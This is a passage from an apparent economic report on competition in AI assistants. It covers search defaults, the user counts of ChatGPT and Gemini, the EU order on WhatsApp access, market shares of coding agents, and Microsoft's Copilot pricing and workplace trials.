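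Many of Google's users had only a weak preference for it. An offer of $1 raised Bing's share of searches to 31 per cent during the two weeks, and $10 raised it to 64 per cent. But $25 raised it only to 74 per cent, so about a quarter of searches stayed with Google.

Nobody asked the last group in the table to choose again after their two days with Bing, and many of them kept using it. In the exit survey, 38 per cent of those still using Bing said they preferred it, while 42 per cent had forgotten to change back or found it too much trouble. A default can therefore introduce people to a product they come to like, as well as keep people who would rather use another.

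One part of the experiment tested whether people use a product less when they experience its poor quality themselves. For some people on the $10 trial, the extension secretly reversed the order of Bing's ordinary results on each page, so that the most relevant links came last. These people rated Bing lower, but its market share fell by only 3.4 percentage points. The estimate is imprecise, and the true drop could be anywhere from zero to about nine points, but even nine points would be small given that the results were in reverse order.

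Allcott and colleagues then used a model to estimate that Bing's share of the American desktop market would rise from 11 to 24 per cent if everyone knew how good Google and Bing were, paid attention and could switch without effort. Google would still have about three-quarters of the market, so most of its lead seems to reflect what people want, though defaults and ignorance add to it.

The model also gives a rough forecast for different remedies:

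| Remedy | Estimated effect on market share | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome asks people to choose when they install it | Bing gains 1.3 points | Small benefit |
| Bing becomes the default on all browsers | Bing gains 39 points | Average loss worth $73 a year |
| Bing becomes the default, and the browser asks people to choose later | Google loses 15 points | Almost none |
| Google shares search data with Bing | Almost none | Almost none |

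The 2025 remedies rely on data sharing, but the forecast suggests that it may have only a small effect. Using Bing's records, the researchers estimated that access to Google's data would raise the share of searches in which someone clicks a result from 23.5 to 24.8 per cent. They consider this estimate more speculative than the rest of their work, and it covers only data on queries and clicks, which is one of several advantages of a large search engine.

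Everyone in the experiment used a desktop or laptop, and the researchers think switching could be harder on phones. The closest evidence from phones comes from Europe, where Google began asking buyers of new Android devices to choose a search engine after it lost an EU case in 2018. According to Allcott and colleagues, a 2025 study by Decarolis, Li and Paternollo found that the prompt had little effect, much like the active choice in the experiment.

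A better product therefore will not necessarily win just because people can install or select it in seconds. They also need a reason to try it, and a Google user who thinks Bing is worse has no reason to spend even ten seconds checking.

### ChatGPT's growth without a phone platform

OpenAI released ChatGPT as a website in November 2022 and had no phone app until May 2023. iPhones already came with Siri, and most Android phones outside China came with Google Assistant. Neither assistant could draft a letter of complaint or explain a piece of code, while ChatGPT could do both. Users could see the difference after asking one question, whereas Google and Bing give similar results for most searches.

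Quality can't fully explain ChatGPT's lead. In 2023 Microsoft put a free assistant built on OpenAI's own models into Bing, Edge and Windows, where it was available to an enormous number of people, but ChatGPT stayed far ahead. People already knew ChatGPT by name and had little reason to try something that gave much the same answers. They started with ChatGPT even though no phone or computer maker had made it the default.

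In late February 2026, ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users. OpenAI announced in August that it had passed 1 billion active users, later than it had hoped because of competition, CTV News reported. The latest figure, in OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), is a "collective 1.2B weekly users" at the end of September. The word "collective" suggests this may include users of OpenAI's other products.

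By Google's count, the Gemini app had 650 million monthly users in the third quarter of 2025, 950 million in July 2026 and more than 1 billion by the end of October (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*).

Monthly and weekly user counts measure different things. Someone who opens an assistant once in October counts as a monthly user for October, but as a weekly user in only one of its weeks. Gemini's billion monthly users would amount to a billion weekly users if they all opened it every day, but only about 230 million if each opened it on one random day a month. Alphabet, Google's parent company, doesn't give a daily figure that would narrow this down.

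Everyone who uses a product in a given week also uses it in that month, so OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users mean it must have at least that many monthly users by its own definition. That puts it ahead of Gemini unless Gemini is well past the billion that Alphabet announced. The closest to a like-for-like comparison is from the middle of the year. Hale (2026), in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, put ChatGPT at over a billion monthly users in June, a month before Alphabet gave its figure of 950 million for Gemini.

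User counts also don't measure how much each person uses an app. OpenAI claimed in early 2026 that ChatGPT had six times as many monthly web visits and mobile sessions as the next largest AI app. The gap between ChatGPT's and Gemini's user numbers was much smaller, which would make sense if many Gemini users opened the app only occasionally.

### Gemini's gains from Android

Gemini has since narrowed the gap in use, at least in the United States. Rijo reports estimates by the research firm Comscore that Gemini's share of the prompts Americans sent to seven assistants rose from 17 to 30 per cent between January and June 2026, while ChatGPT's fell from 70 to 50 per cent. Comscore did not publish the size of its panels or a margin of error. Sensor Tower, using a different measure, put ChatGPT below half of the assistant market in June, according to Ubergizmo's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Loses Majority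 AI Assistant Market Share* (2026).

ChatGPT's weekly users still grew by a third between February and September, by OpenAI's count. Many people seem to have added a second assistant without giving up the first. Keys (2026), in *Comscore*, attributes ChatGPT's falling share to consumers who "sampled and integrated competing products". This practice, called multi-homing, is easy on a phone because the second app can be free and sits next to the first.

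Most people who adopted Gemini did so through the app on Android devices, and only one user in ten is on an Apple device, according to Telecompaper's *Google passes 1 bln monthly users for Gemini app*. Roughly a quarter of the world's smartphones are iPhones, so if iPhone and Android owners were equally keen on Gemini, Apple's share of its users should be closer to a quarter. Differences between the countries where each kind of phone is popular could explain some of the gap, but the gap suggests that Android is bringing in many people who would not have looked for Gemini themselves.

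Google had been putting Gemini on Android phones since 2024, so Android distribution alone doesn't explain why Gemini's share of American prompts nearly doubled in five months of 2026. By late 2025, Google's models had also caught up with OpenAI's on many public tests. Similarly, Internet Explorer already came with Windows when its share began to rise quickly, at a point when it had become nearly as good as Netscape's browser.

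Google reserves its best Gemini models for paying users. Since 9 October 2026, free accounts have had access only to Flash-Lite, having lost Flash and Pro, and consumers have to pay for Gemini 4 Argon, which Google released that month. Google gave no reason for the change, but every request costs money, so a company with a billion users has an obvious motive to give most of them a cheaper model. This leaves some room for a competitor that can afford to offer a better free product.

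### Gemini inside Siri

Apple has its own phone platform, but its assistant, Siri, was weak until recently. Many iPhone owners downloaded ChatGPT or Gemini, and from December 2024 Siri could also pass some questions to ChatGPT. In June 2026, Apple turned to Google's Gemini to power a new Siri and other AI features on the iPhone, as Gulf News' *Apple bets on AI again* reported. The new Siri is part of iOS 27, that year's version of the iPhone's software. Miller (2026), in *Craig Federighi details Apple’s collaboration with Google for Siri AI*, covered a talk on the partnership by the Apple executive who leads the Siri team.

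Apple chose Google's model for Siri, and iPhone owners had no say. They still see Siri, so Apple could later switch to another company's model without most of them noticing. Apple pays Google about $1 billion a year for the model, according to press reports from late 2025. In 2022, Google paid Apple about $20 billion to be the default search engine. The search default brings Google users who click on its adverts, whereas people who use Google's model through Siri remain Apple's users.

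The deal counts against the idea that the best product wins on phones, because Apple can make up for a weak assistant by buying a better model. If the new Siri is good enough, fewer people will have a reason to install another assistant. The owner of an office suite can also buy a better model to improve a weak assistant.

### Rival assistants inside WhatsApp

Many people, especially outside the United States, spend more time in WhatsApp than in any other app. AI companies had used WhatsApp's business tools to let people message an assistant as they would a friend. In October 2025 Meta, which owns WhatsApp and has its own assistant, announced new terms that would bar general-purpose assistants starting in January 2026. A shop could still use AI to answer customers' questions, but OpenAI couldn't offer ChatGPT on WhatsApp.

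Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the new terms in Italy that December, and the European Commission opened an investigation covering most of the EU. Meta then offered to let the assistants back onto WhatsApp for a fee. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, thought the fee so high that it was "not economically sustainable for competitors" (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*).

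On 9 June 2026 the European Commission ordered Meta to restore rival AI chatbots' free access to WhatsApp within five working days. Meta must restore the terms that applied before October 2025, according to The US News' *Meta told to give competing AI chatbots WhatsApp access*. The Commission had not used this kind of temporary order since 2019, according to The Straits Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026). The order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029, and Meta faces a fine of up to 10 per cent of its annual revenue if it disobeys.

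Meta said it would appeal the order, calling it "regulatory overreach" that lets OpenAI and other very large companies use a paid product for free, at the expense of the European businesses that pay for it. It also argued that AI companies don't need WhatsApp and that their assistants strained its systems. The Commission rejected these two arguments in the full text of its decision, summarised in MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

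Meta has a point about OpenAI, which reaches most of its users through its own app and website. The argument is weaker for a small company whose assistant works mainly through text messages, because it would have to persuade people to install an unfamiliar app. Losing access to WhatsApp would matter very little to such a company if everyone readily tried new apps.

The Commission issued its order eight months after Meta's new terms, whereas in the Teams case it took three years just to open a formal investigation after Slack complained. The order is provisional, and the Commission has not yet decided whether Meta broke the law.

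### Phones and organisations compared

Phones turn out to be a less open market than they look, but they are still much more open than most workplaces.

| | Phones | Organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | The person who uses the product | Managers and IT staff, usually for many people at once |
| Who pays | The user, or nobody for a free version | The employer |
| Time to try a rival | Under a minute | Often weeks or months, including security and legal review |
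| Using two products | Easy, and often free | Takes a second contract and a budget for it |
| Access to data | An outside app starts with what the user gives it, while the phone's own assistant may reach more | An outside product needs connectors and an administrator's approval, while the suite's assistant starts with access |
| Who controls the default | The phone or software maker, though users can often change it | The suite's supplier and the administrator, with little say for users |

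The most important difference may be the time it takes to try a rival. In the search experiment, people who changed their minds almost always did so after using Bing. An employee whose company has approved only one assistant can't try a rival at work. The researchers also note that no participant used an employer-managed computer, so they may have underestimated how strongly an institution's defaults discourage switching.

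A company buying 10,000 seats for an AI assistant has more to gain from a careful comparison than someone picking a free search engine, because its choice could save or waste millions. It can give two groups of staff different assistants for a month and measure what they get done. In principle this should make organisations better judges of quality than people on their phones. But some English councils adopted Copilot without evaluating any competing assistant, even though they could have run a similar trial.

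Access to data also mattered less in ChatGPT's rise than it would in an office. A person who wants a recipe or help with an essay can type in everything the assistant needs, without connecting it to email or files. Data access may be becoming more important on phones. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, says people already use the Gemini app for complex tasks with several steps, according to Rijo. An assistant that rearranges a trip needs access to the user's calendar, messages and bookings, and the company that runs the phone or the email account is in a good position to provide it.

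ChatGPT's popularity on phones is therefore weak evidence that it would win an open competition for office use, and such competitions are rare. Its popularity could still influence one, because people who have used ChatGPT at home for a year have already tried it at length, which most Google users never did with Bing. They may ask their employer for it or open a personal account at work.

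## AI coding tools: GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code

Newcomers have gained more ground against Microsoft in tools for programmers than anywhere else in business software. GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, led this market for several years. By mid-2026, almost twice as many programmers used Anthropic's Claude Code at work as used Copilot.

Microsoft started with the advantages of an established platform. It owns GitHub, the most widely used website for storing and reviewing code, and makes Visual Studio Code, the most widely used code editor. It had early access to OpenAI's models, and its sales staff already dealt with most large companies. GitHub Copilot is a separate product from the Copilot in Word and Excel, but many of the same companies buy both.

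### From suggesting lines to doing whole tasks

At its public release in June 2022, GitHub Copilot suggested the next few lines of code as a programmer typed. Cursor, a code editor from the start-up Anysphere, followed in 2023 and could change several files in response to a request in plain English. Anthropic previewed Claude Code in February 2025 and released it fully that May. A programmer describes a task, and the agent finds the relevant files, edits them, runs the program's tests and uses any errors to revise its edits. OpenAI's Codex does similar work.

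GitHub also added agents to Copilot in 2025, so it wasn't very late. But programmers had to learn a new way of working whichever agent they chose, so challengers had a chance to win them over, as Excel and Word did when users moved to Windows.

The best figures on what happened next come from JetBrains, which makes programming software and sells its own AI tools. *Which AI Coding Tools Do Developers Actually Use at Work?* (2026) reports JetBrains' January survey of more than 10,000 programmers, whom it recruited mainly through Instagram adverts that didn't mention AI. *AI Coding Agents* (2026) covers a separate JetBrains survey of more than 15,000 programmers between May and July. JetBrains weighted both surveys to match the world's programmers.

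Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys volunteers. *Agents on a leash* (2026) gives results from the site's April survey of 1,100 people, and *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) describes its much larger annual survey.

| Survey | What it measured | GitHub Copilot | Cursor | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JetBrains, mid-2025 | Use at work | 29% | – | About 3% | – |
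| JetBrains, January 2026 | Use at work | 29% | 18% | 18% | 3% |
| Stack Overflow, April 2026 | Any use in the past six months | 61% | 20% | 51% | 20% |
| JetBrains, May–July 2026 | Use at work | 21% | 12% | 39% | 16% |
| Stack Overflow, annual survey for 2026 | Use, apparently among people who use coding agents | 59% | – | 66% | – |

The latest Stack Overflow and JetBrains surveys both found Claude Code ahead of Copilot, but they differ on how far Copilot has fallen. Stack Overflow's shares are higher partly because it counted different things. Its sample may also include more occasional coders because, as Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* notes, the 2026 survey no longer asked whether respondents were developers by profession. JetBrains' figures are the better guide to what programmers use for their jobs.

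Businesses spent $34 billion on AI coding in 2026, according to Rojas (*Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*, 2026). Anthropic said in February that Claude Code's annualized revenue was more than $2.5 billion. The blogger baeseokjae put Cursor's at over $2 billion in the same month, and counted 4.7 million paying subscribers for Copilot.

### Who picks the tool

JetBrains concluded from its January survey that "product excellence now outweighs ecosystem lock-in". That is truer of small companies than of large ones.

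Orosz (2026), in *Deepdive*, asked ten technology companies how they chose their tools. Those with fewer than about 60 engineers typically tried a tool for two weeks and kept it if the engineers liked it. At one start-up, the five engineers were split between Cursor and Claude Code, and six months later nearly all used Claude Code.

Larger companies bought tools in much the same way as the English councils. A software company with 500 staff gave its programmers Copilot, probably because it already had Microsoft 365, and then couldn't approve any other tool for six months. One of its senior engineers was sure that colleagues were paying for unapproved tools themselves. A company with 900 staff also started with Copilot because it was already a Microsoft customer. Its executives didn't want to raise spending from $40 a month per programmer to $65 for Cursor, let alone about $150 for Claude.

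Orosz also surveyed subscribers to his newsletter for *AI Tooling for Software Engineers in 2026* and received 906 responses. Claude Code was the most used tool overall, and 75 per cent of respondents at the smallest companies used it. Tessl, a company that sells tools for AI coding, pointed out that Copilot came first among respondents at companies with more than 10,000 employees. JetBrains found the same pattern in January, when 40 per cent of programmers at companies with over 5,000 staff used Copilot, compared with 29 per cent overall.

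The platform owner does better where a central department buys the tools, even though the products and the profession are the same, which is strong evidence that the buyer matters. Large companies also differ in other ways, such as stricter security rules, so the buyer may not explain the whole gap. Copilot's lead at large companies doesn't seem to come from users liking it more. When Orosz asked which tools people loved using, 46 per cent of respondents named Claude Code, 19 per cent Cursor and 9 per cent Copilot.

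Orosz suggests that Claude Code was too new to have passed large companies' approval processes, in which case Copilot's lead among them would shrink with time. Wealthsimple, a Canadian financial company with about 1,500 staff, has already given Claude Code to all its engineers. Its chief technology officer made the decision, partly from personal conviction. Software companies often have someone in charge who can judge a coding tool from direct experience, while a council's cabinet is unlikely to have comparable expertise in spreadsheets.

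The newcomers also won despite higher prices. Moving from a $40 Copilot plan to Claude costs about $110 more a month. If a programmer costs the employer $10,000 a month for 160 hours of work, Claude has to save only about two more hours a month than Copilot to cover the difference. A programmer who notices that saving can make a good case to a manager for switching.

### Checking the result

Programmers can see whether code works by running it, and many projects have automatic tests that take only minutes. A programmer can therefore give two agents the same task and know within a few hours which one completed it. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 48 per cent of respondents said they trusted AI output when they could easily verify it, by far the most common answer.

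Quick checks make differences in quality easier to see, but they don't inherently favour newcomers, because Copilot's code is just as easy to run. They also miss many problems, since code can pass its tests and still be insecure or hard to change later. Smith (2026), in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*, argues that verification is becoming the biggest bottleneck in software development as agents produce more code.

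Managers find it even harder to tell which tool makes a whole team more productive. Every company in Orosz's interviews struggled to measure this. A large financial company ran three AI reviewers on about 50 proposed changes and scored around 450 of their comments. It rated Cursor the most precise, Claude the most balanced and Copilot the most focused on quality, so the test did not clearly show which one to buy. GitHub has reported that 88 per cent of Copilot users feel more productive, but in a survey by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, only 26 per cent of respondents had found a significant boost from AI tools.

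Quick checking probably helped newcomers to the market mainly because individual programmers could judge a tool by their own work, without waiting for a company-wide measurement.

### Code that any tool can open

Source code is plain text, and programmers usually keep a complete copy of a project on their own computers, even if their company stores the shared version on GitHub. Git, the system that tracks changes, is free and open source. A new agent can therefore start work on a project without going through GitHub. Microsoft had also published most of the code for Visual Studio Code, and Anysphere built Cursor from it, so people who switched to Cursor kept a familiar editor and most of their add-ons.

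Even the instructions that teams write for their agents are easy to reuse across tools. One start-up told Orosz that Claude Code, Cursor and a separate code reviewer all read the same two text files, which describe how the team wants its code written.

Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub Copilot Swamps Gemini Code Assist Amazon Q Among Engineers* (2025) reported that 48 per cent of companies in a mid-2025 survey used two or more AI coding tools, and most of Orosz's respondents used between two and four. A programmer could try Cursor while their employer kept paying for Copilot, and could then drop Copilot or continue using both.

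Open formats made it easy to leave Copilot once something better appeared, and also to leave Cursor, whose share fell by a third in the first half of 2026. They can't explain why users left Copilot when they did, because code was just as open when Copilot led the market.

### Training the model and the tool together

Anthropic and OpenAI make both a coding agent and the model inside it. They can give a model thousands of programming tasks, have it search and edit code and run tests with the commands the finished product uses, and reward the attempts that pass. A company that buys its models can improve the instructions it sends them but usually can't retrain them in this way.

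Claude Code's success seems to support this explanation. In Orosz's survey, respondents named two of Anthropic's models for coding more often than all other models combined. Copilot and Cursor also offered Anthropic's models, so programmers did not need Claude Code to use them, but many still preferred it.

Training is only one possible reason for that preference. Claude Code may have been better designed or offered more use of the model for the money. Some Copilot users never tried the better models available to them. At the 500-person company that adopted Copilot, the default was a ten-month-old OpenAI model, and many programmers didn't know whether they could change it.

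Other companies that train a model and a tool together have had mixed results. OpenAI released a model trained for Codex in September 2025, yet only 3 per cent of programmers used Codex at work in January. Its share rose to 16 per cent after OpenAI launched a desktop app and promoted it in ChatGPT. Over the same months, the share of programmers who had heard of Codex rose from 27 to 65 per cent, so publicity probably contributed along with better models. Google's Antigravity stayed at 6 per cent. OpenCode, an open-source agent with no model of its own, reached 7 per cent.

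Of the four explanations, this one has the weakest evidence and the freedom to choose has the strongest. Open formats made that freedom easy to use.

### GitHub sells its rivals' agents

GitHub responded by offering its competitors' products. It began adding models from Anthropic and Google to Copilot in October 2024, and a year later announced that customers would be able to run other companies' agents, including Claude and Codex, inside GitHub. This lets a customer who prefers Claude get it through an existing GitHub contract.

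Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that Copilot and GitHub help customers avoid getting locked in to one model, because a model router makes the models compete for each task (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*). Microsoft now uses several companies' models in Office too.

GitHub also keeps much of its business when Copilot loses users. Many programmers have replaced Microsoft's Copilot with Anthropic's Claude Code, but they usually still send their code to GitHub, where colleagues review it before it goes into use. SpaceX may try to displace GitHub as well, since its products now include Grok Origin, a place for AI agents to store code.

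In spring 2026 GitHub also announced charges for heavier use on top of the subscription. By October its agents' use of credits had more than doubled, according to Millward. Usage-based billing helps cover the cost of long agent tasks, but it weakens Copilot's appeal as a cheap option that companies already have, because a heavy user's bill may be close to what a rival charges.

The newcomers may have to raise their prices too. An engineer at the 900-person company told Orosz that Claude Code and Codex were "definitely eating the costs right now" and that this wouldn't last. If the engineer is right, part of the newcomers' gain came from selling below cost, and higher prices will show how much programmers value the difference between their tools and the established ones.

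### Cursor's suppliers and its sale

Cursor competed with Anthropic and OpenAI while buying models from both. Suppose a programmer's monthly use costs Anthropic $60 in computing, and Anthropic charges Cursor $100 for it. Cursor loses money at any price below $100, while Anthropic can sell the same use through Claude Code for $80 and make a profit. In October 2025, Cursor released its own coding model, Composer, which reduced its dependence on their models but didn't end it.

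A supplier can also stop selling access to its models. In June 2025, Anthropic cut off most of the access that another editor, Windsurf, had to its models, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy the company. After Cursor agreed to join SpaceX, whose AI division makes the Grok models, OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would end Cursor's access on 12 November. It later postponed the cutoff without setting a new date, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026).

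SpaceX completed the purchase on 14 August, paying in shares and valuing Cursor at $60 billion. These details come from SpaceX's filings, as reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026). The filings also show that Cursor brought in $608 million between the purchase and the end of September. That is a rate of about $4.6 billion a year, more than double baeseokjae's figure for February. Cursor's revenue grew while its share of programmers fell. The most likely reason is that the remaining customers ran agents for longer and each paid more.

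On 30 November SpaceX changed Cursor's name to Grok Build but kept the agent software that had made the product popular (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). Ehsan (2026), in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build*, points out that programmers had chosen Cursor partly because it seemed not to favor any one model. Grok Build still offers Anthropic's and Google's models, and its terminal version can import settings from Claude Code and continue work begun there. The new owner can't have caused Cursor's loss of share, because JetBrains finished its survey before the purchase closed.

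### Spreadsheets, documents and email

Office work meets fewer of the conditions that helped newcomers in coding.

| Condition | Spreadsheets | Documents | Email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users choose the tool | Mainly in small firms | Mainly in small firms | Rarely |
| Quick to check results | Partly | Rarely | Rarely |
| Any tool can read the data | Mostly | Mostly | Only with the employer's permission |
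| Model and tool trained together | Possible | Possible, but harder to grade | Possible, but harder to grade |

Spreadsheets come closest to code because some of the work can be checked automatically. An agent can recalculate a sheet and confirm that the totals match, and an AI developer can train a model on tasks with known answers. But a forecast built on the wrong growth rate produces no error message, so someone who knows the business has to notice the mistake.

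Reports and contracts can't be tested the way code can. A lawyer can judge a draft only by reading it, and may not learn that a clause was badly worded until a dispute arises years later. A company would struggle to see small differences in quality between two assistants in a two-week trial, which helps the one it already has.

An outside assistant can open a Word or Excel file that a worker uploads, because both formats are public. But much of an office worker's material is on systems that the assistant can reach only through connectors, whereas a programmer's laptop usually holds the whole project. Email is the extreme case, because the assistant needs access to the whole mailbox and nobody can test a reply before the client reads it.

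## Copilot and Gemini inside the office suite

Microsoft and Google both sell AI assistants to companies that already use their office suites, but charge for them differently. Microsoft has mostly sold the full version of Copilot as a paid extra, so each customer must decide whether it is worth the price. Google includes Gemini in the price of Workspace, so customers get it without choosing to buy it separately. Copilot's sales are therefore better evidence of how much employers value these assistants than the number of people with access to Gemini.

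### From a $30 add-on to a bundle

Microsoft released Copilot to large businesses in November 2023 at $30 per user a month. A company on E5, then the most expensive version of the suite, was paying $57 per user, so adding Copilot raised its per-user bill by more than half. In December 2025 Microsoft introduced Copilot Business, an add-on for firms with up to 300 users, at $21 per user.

In May 2026 Microsoft began selling E7, which combines Copilot with E5 and other products for $99. *Microsoft unveils Copilot Cowork agents built on Anthropic’s AI* (Kahn, 2026) lists the separate prices of its main parts as $60 for E5, $30 for Copilot, $15 for Agent 365 and $12 for the Entra Suite. Administrators use Agent 365 to monitor and control AI agents, and the Entra Suite to manage who can sign in to what. Bought separately, the four cost $117, so E7 saves $18 for a customer who wants all of them.

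How cheap this makes Copilot depends on what else the customer would buy.

| What the customer would buy without Copilot | Price without Copilot | Lowest price with Copilot | Extra cost of Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| E5 | $60 | $90, bought separately | $30 |
| E5 and the Entra Suite | $72 | $99, as E7 | $27 |
| E5 and Agent 365 | $75 | $99, as E7 | $24 |
| E5, the Entra Suite and Agent 365 | $87 | $99, as E7 | $12 |

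For a company in the last row, an outside assistant at $20 costs $8 more than Copilot, so it has to be worth at least $8 more. For a company in the first row, the same assistant is $10 cheaper than Copilot. Agent 365 can also manage agents built with other companies' software, so a customer might buy it to control a rival's agents, which would also make Copilot cheaper to add. These are list prices, and large customers often negotiate their own.

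Small firms get a steeper discount. *Microsoft Copilot Business Now Sells Without Microsoft 365* (KBY Technologies, 2026) reports that on 4 December 2026 Microsoft listed the Business Standard suite with Copilot at $23.50 on a yearly contract. The suite alone lists for $14, so Copilot adds $9.50, less than half its separate price.

### Copilot without the suite

Until December 2026, customers could buy Copilot only if they also had a suitable Microsoft 365 subscription. This was a form of tying, and its main effect was that a company using Google Workspace couldn't buy Copilot. This kind of tying doesn't exclude rival assistants, because customers could always buy the suite without paying for Copilot.

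On 1 December, Microsoft ended the requirement to buy Copilot as an add-on. *Microsoft bietet Copilot jetzt separat an* (Muchiri, 2026) lists standalone prices of $30 for the enterprise version and $21 for Copilot Business, the same as the old add-ons. Small firms pay $18 in the first year if they sign up by the end of December. The old add-ons are closed to new orders, but existing customers can renew them or change the number of licences, according to Topedia Blog's *Licensing updates for Microsoft Cloud products* (2026).

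The standalone version of Copilot can read and edit a company's Google files and calendars through plugins, and it can create Word, Excel and PowerPoint documents. But Copilot still needs a Microsoft 365 licence to work inside Outlook, Teams and the Office programs. Work IQ, which finds relevant information in a company's emails, meetings and documents, also requires the licence (Microsoft, *Expanding the availability of Copilot*, 2026). A customer without the suite therefore gets a product much closer to ChatGPT or Claude, without Copilot's main advantage over them.

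The pricing also gives small firms little reason to buy Copilot alone. Business Standard with Copilot costs $23.50, only $2.50 more than Copilot alone at its standard price of $21. A firm that pays Google $14 for Workspace and adds Copilot spends $35. It would have to move its email and files to switch to Microsoft's suite, but the lower price is an incentive to do so.

Microsoft advertises Copilot as 84 per cent cheaper than Claude and 63 per cent cheaper than ChatGPT for an everyday user, and 68 and 35 per cent cheaper for an advanced one, citing a report it commissioned from the research firm GigaOm. The claim is surprising, since Anthropic and OpenAI both have business plans at about $20. According to *Microsoft Enables Consumption Billing By Default For Copilot Business* (Millward, 2026), Microsoft argues that its licence covers 15 everyday tasks that could lead to extra charges with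 Claude or ChatGPT. The saving therefore depends on how much a worker uses the assistant, and a light user might never pay those charges.

### How many people use it

Microsoft publishes some figures for Copilot as totals and others only as growth rates.

| Microsoft's announcement | Measure | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Paid seats for the Microsoft 365 suite | Over 450 million |
| January 2026 | Paid Copilot seats | 15 million |
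| March 2026 | Daily use of Copilot | Ten times the level of a year earlier |
| July 2026 | Paid Copilot seats | Over 30 million |
| October 2026 | Daily users of Copilot | Up nearly 50% in three months and more than fivefold in a year |
| October 2026 | User satisfaction | Up nearly 20% in three months |
| October 2026 | Paid E7 seats | "Millions" |

In January, after more than two years on sale, Copilot had reached about one in 30 of the suite's business users. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Takes Aim at ChatGPT*, written by specialists in Microsoft's software, called the number surprisingly small. All these customers already had contracts with Microsoft, and many kept their email and files on its systems, which suggests that distribution alone is not enough to sell an assistant.

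Copilot seats then doubled in about six months to over 30 million, or roughly one in 15 of the suite's users. Xinhua's *Microsoft Q4 revenue rises 18 pct* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella gave the seat figure with the July results. If every seat cost the full $30 a month, Copilot would bring in about $11 billion a year, or 3 per cent of Microsoft's revenue of $331.8 billion. The real amount is probably lower because of discounts and the cheaper version for small firms.

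Press reports in October put Copilot's corporate users at over 30 million, the same figure as in July. Microsoft did not update its seat count with its October results, so it is unclear whether sales kept growing quickly over the summer or slowed.

Some of the growth may also come from E7. A company that buys E7 for its security products gets a Copilot seat for every user on that licence, whether or not they want one. Microsoft doesn't say how many Copilot seats come with E7, and "millions" could be a small or a substantial share of 30 million.

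A paid seat may also go unused. Chris Miller of ATB Technologies, which sells and manages Microsoft's products, said that 80 per cent of a customer's users could be "wasting your license". ATB has a commercial interest in this claim because it advises customers to give Copilot to selected staff and pay for some other work by usage. But it also sells the licences, which makes the claim more credible.

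Microsoft gives only the growth in daily Copilot users, not their number. A fivefold increase could be from 1 million to 5 million, or from 4 million to 20 million. But seats can hardly have increased fivefold between September 2025 and September 2026, because there were already 15 million in January. If Microsoft counts only people with paid seats, a larger share of them must now use Copilot each day.

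The satisfaction figure is harder to interpret. Microsoft called it a record but hasn't given the underlying scores, so a 20 per cent improvement could mean a rise from 40 to 48 out of 100 or from 75 to 90. Microsoft also doesn't publish how many customers renew, which would show what employers think of Copilot after paying for it for a year.

### What happened in trials

The British government ran one of the largest trials of Copilot, giving licences to 20,000 civil servants from September to December 2024. They reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, according to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), and more than 80 per cent did not want to go back to working without it. Twenty-six minutes a day is about nine hours a month, so at $30 a month Copilot would cost little more than $3 for each hour saved.

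But people are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them, and the trial had no comparison group. In the same period, the Department for Business and Trade gave out 1,000 licences and watched some staff do set tasks with and without Copilot. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) reported that people using Copilot summarised reports and wrote emails faster and better, although the time saved on emails was tiny. They made slides about seven minutes faster, but the slides were worse. Their data analysis in Excel was slower and less accurate.

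The department observed only a few people doing each task, so these results are uncertain. In its survey, 72 per cent of users were satisfied with Copilot, but the department found no good evidence that the time they saved had made it more productive. Workers may well like an assistant that makes dull tasks easier even if they don't get more done.

A randomised experiment gives stronger evidence. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe, Immorlica and Stanton, 2025) studied 7,137 workers at 66 large firms, half of whom received an early version of Copilot. The researchers measured how workers spent their time using activity records from Microsoft's programs rather than the workers' own estimates. In the second half of the six-month experiment, people who used Copilot spent two fewer hours a week on email and worked less outside normal hours.

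The researchers found no change in the number or kinds of tasks people did. They suggest that people can easily change how they handle their own email, but that changing meetings or the division of work requires colleagues to change too. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft, which might be expected to favour Copilot, but random selection and activity records leave less room for bias than a survey does.

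All three studies compared having Copilot with not having it. They can help an employer decide whether to buy an assistant, but they can't show whether ChatGPT or Claude would have saved more time. No large public trial has randomly assigned staff to different assistants, though one would cost little compared with a contract for thousands of seats.

### Workers who could choose

Surveys of workers with access to several assistants allow a more direct comparison, and Copilot did badly in them. Recon Analytics, a research firm that surveyed more than 150,000 Americans, reported in early 2026 that among workers with access to Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini, 8 per cent mainly used Copilot and 70 per cent mainly used ChatGPT. Among Americans with any paid AI subscription, the share who mainly used Copilot fell from 18.8 per cent in July 2025 to 11.5 per cent in January 2026.

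The drug company Amgen planned to give Copilot to 20,000 employees. About a year later, many of them had moved to ChatGPT, Bloomberg reported in June 2025. Amgen kept Copilot for work in Microsoft programs such as Outlook and Teams.

Better models can't fully explain why workers preferred ChatGPT to Copilot, because Copilot ran mainly on OpenAI's models for most of this period. ChatGPT often received new models and features sooner, and many people already used it at home. Copilot could read their work email, but that evidently wasn't enough to make it their main assistant.

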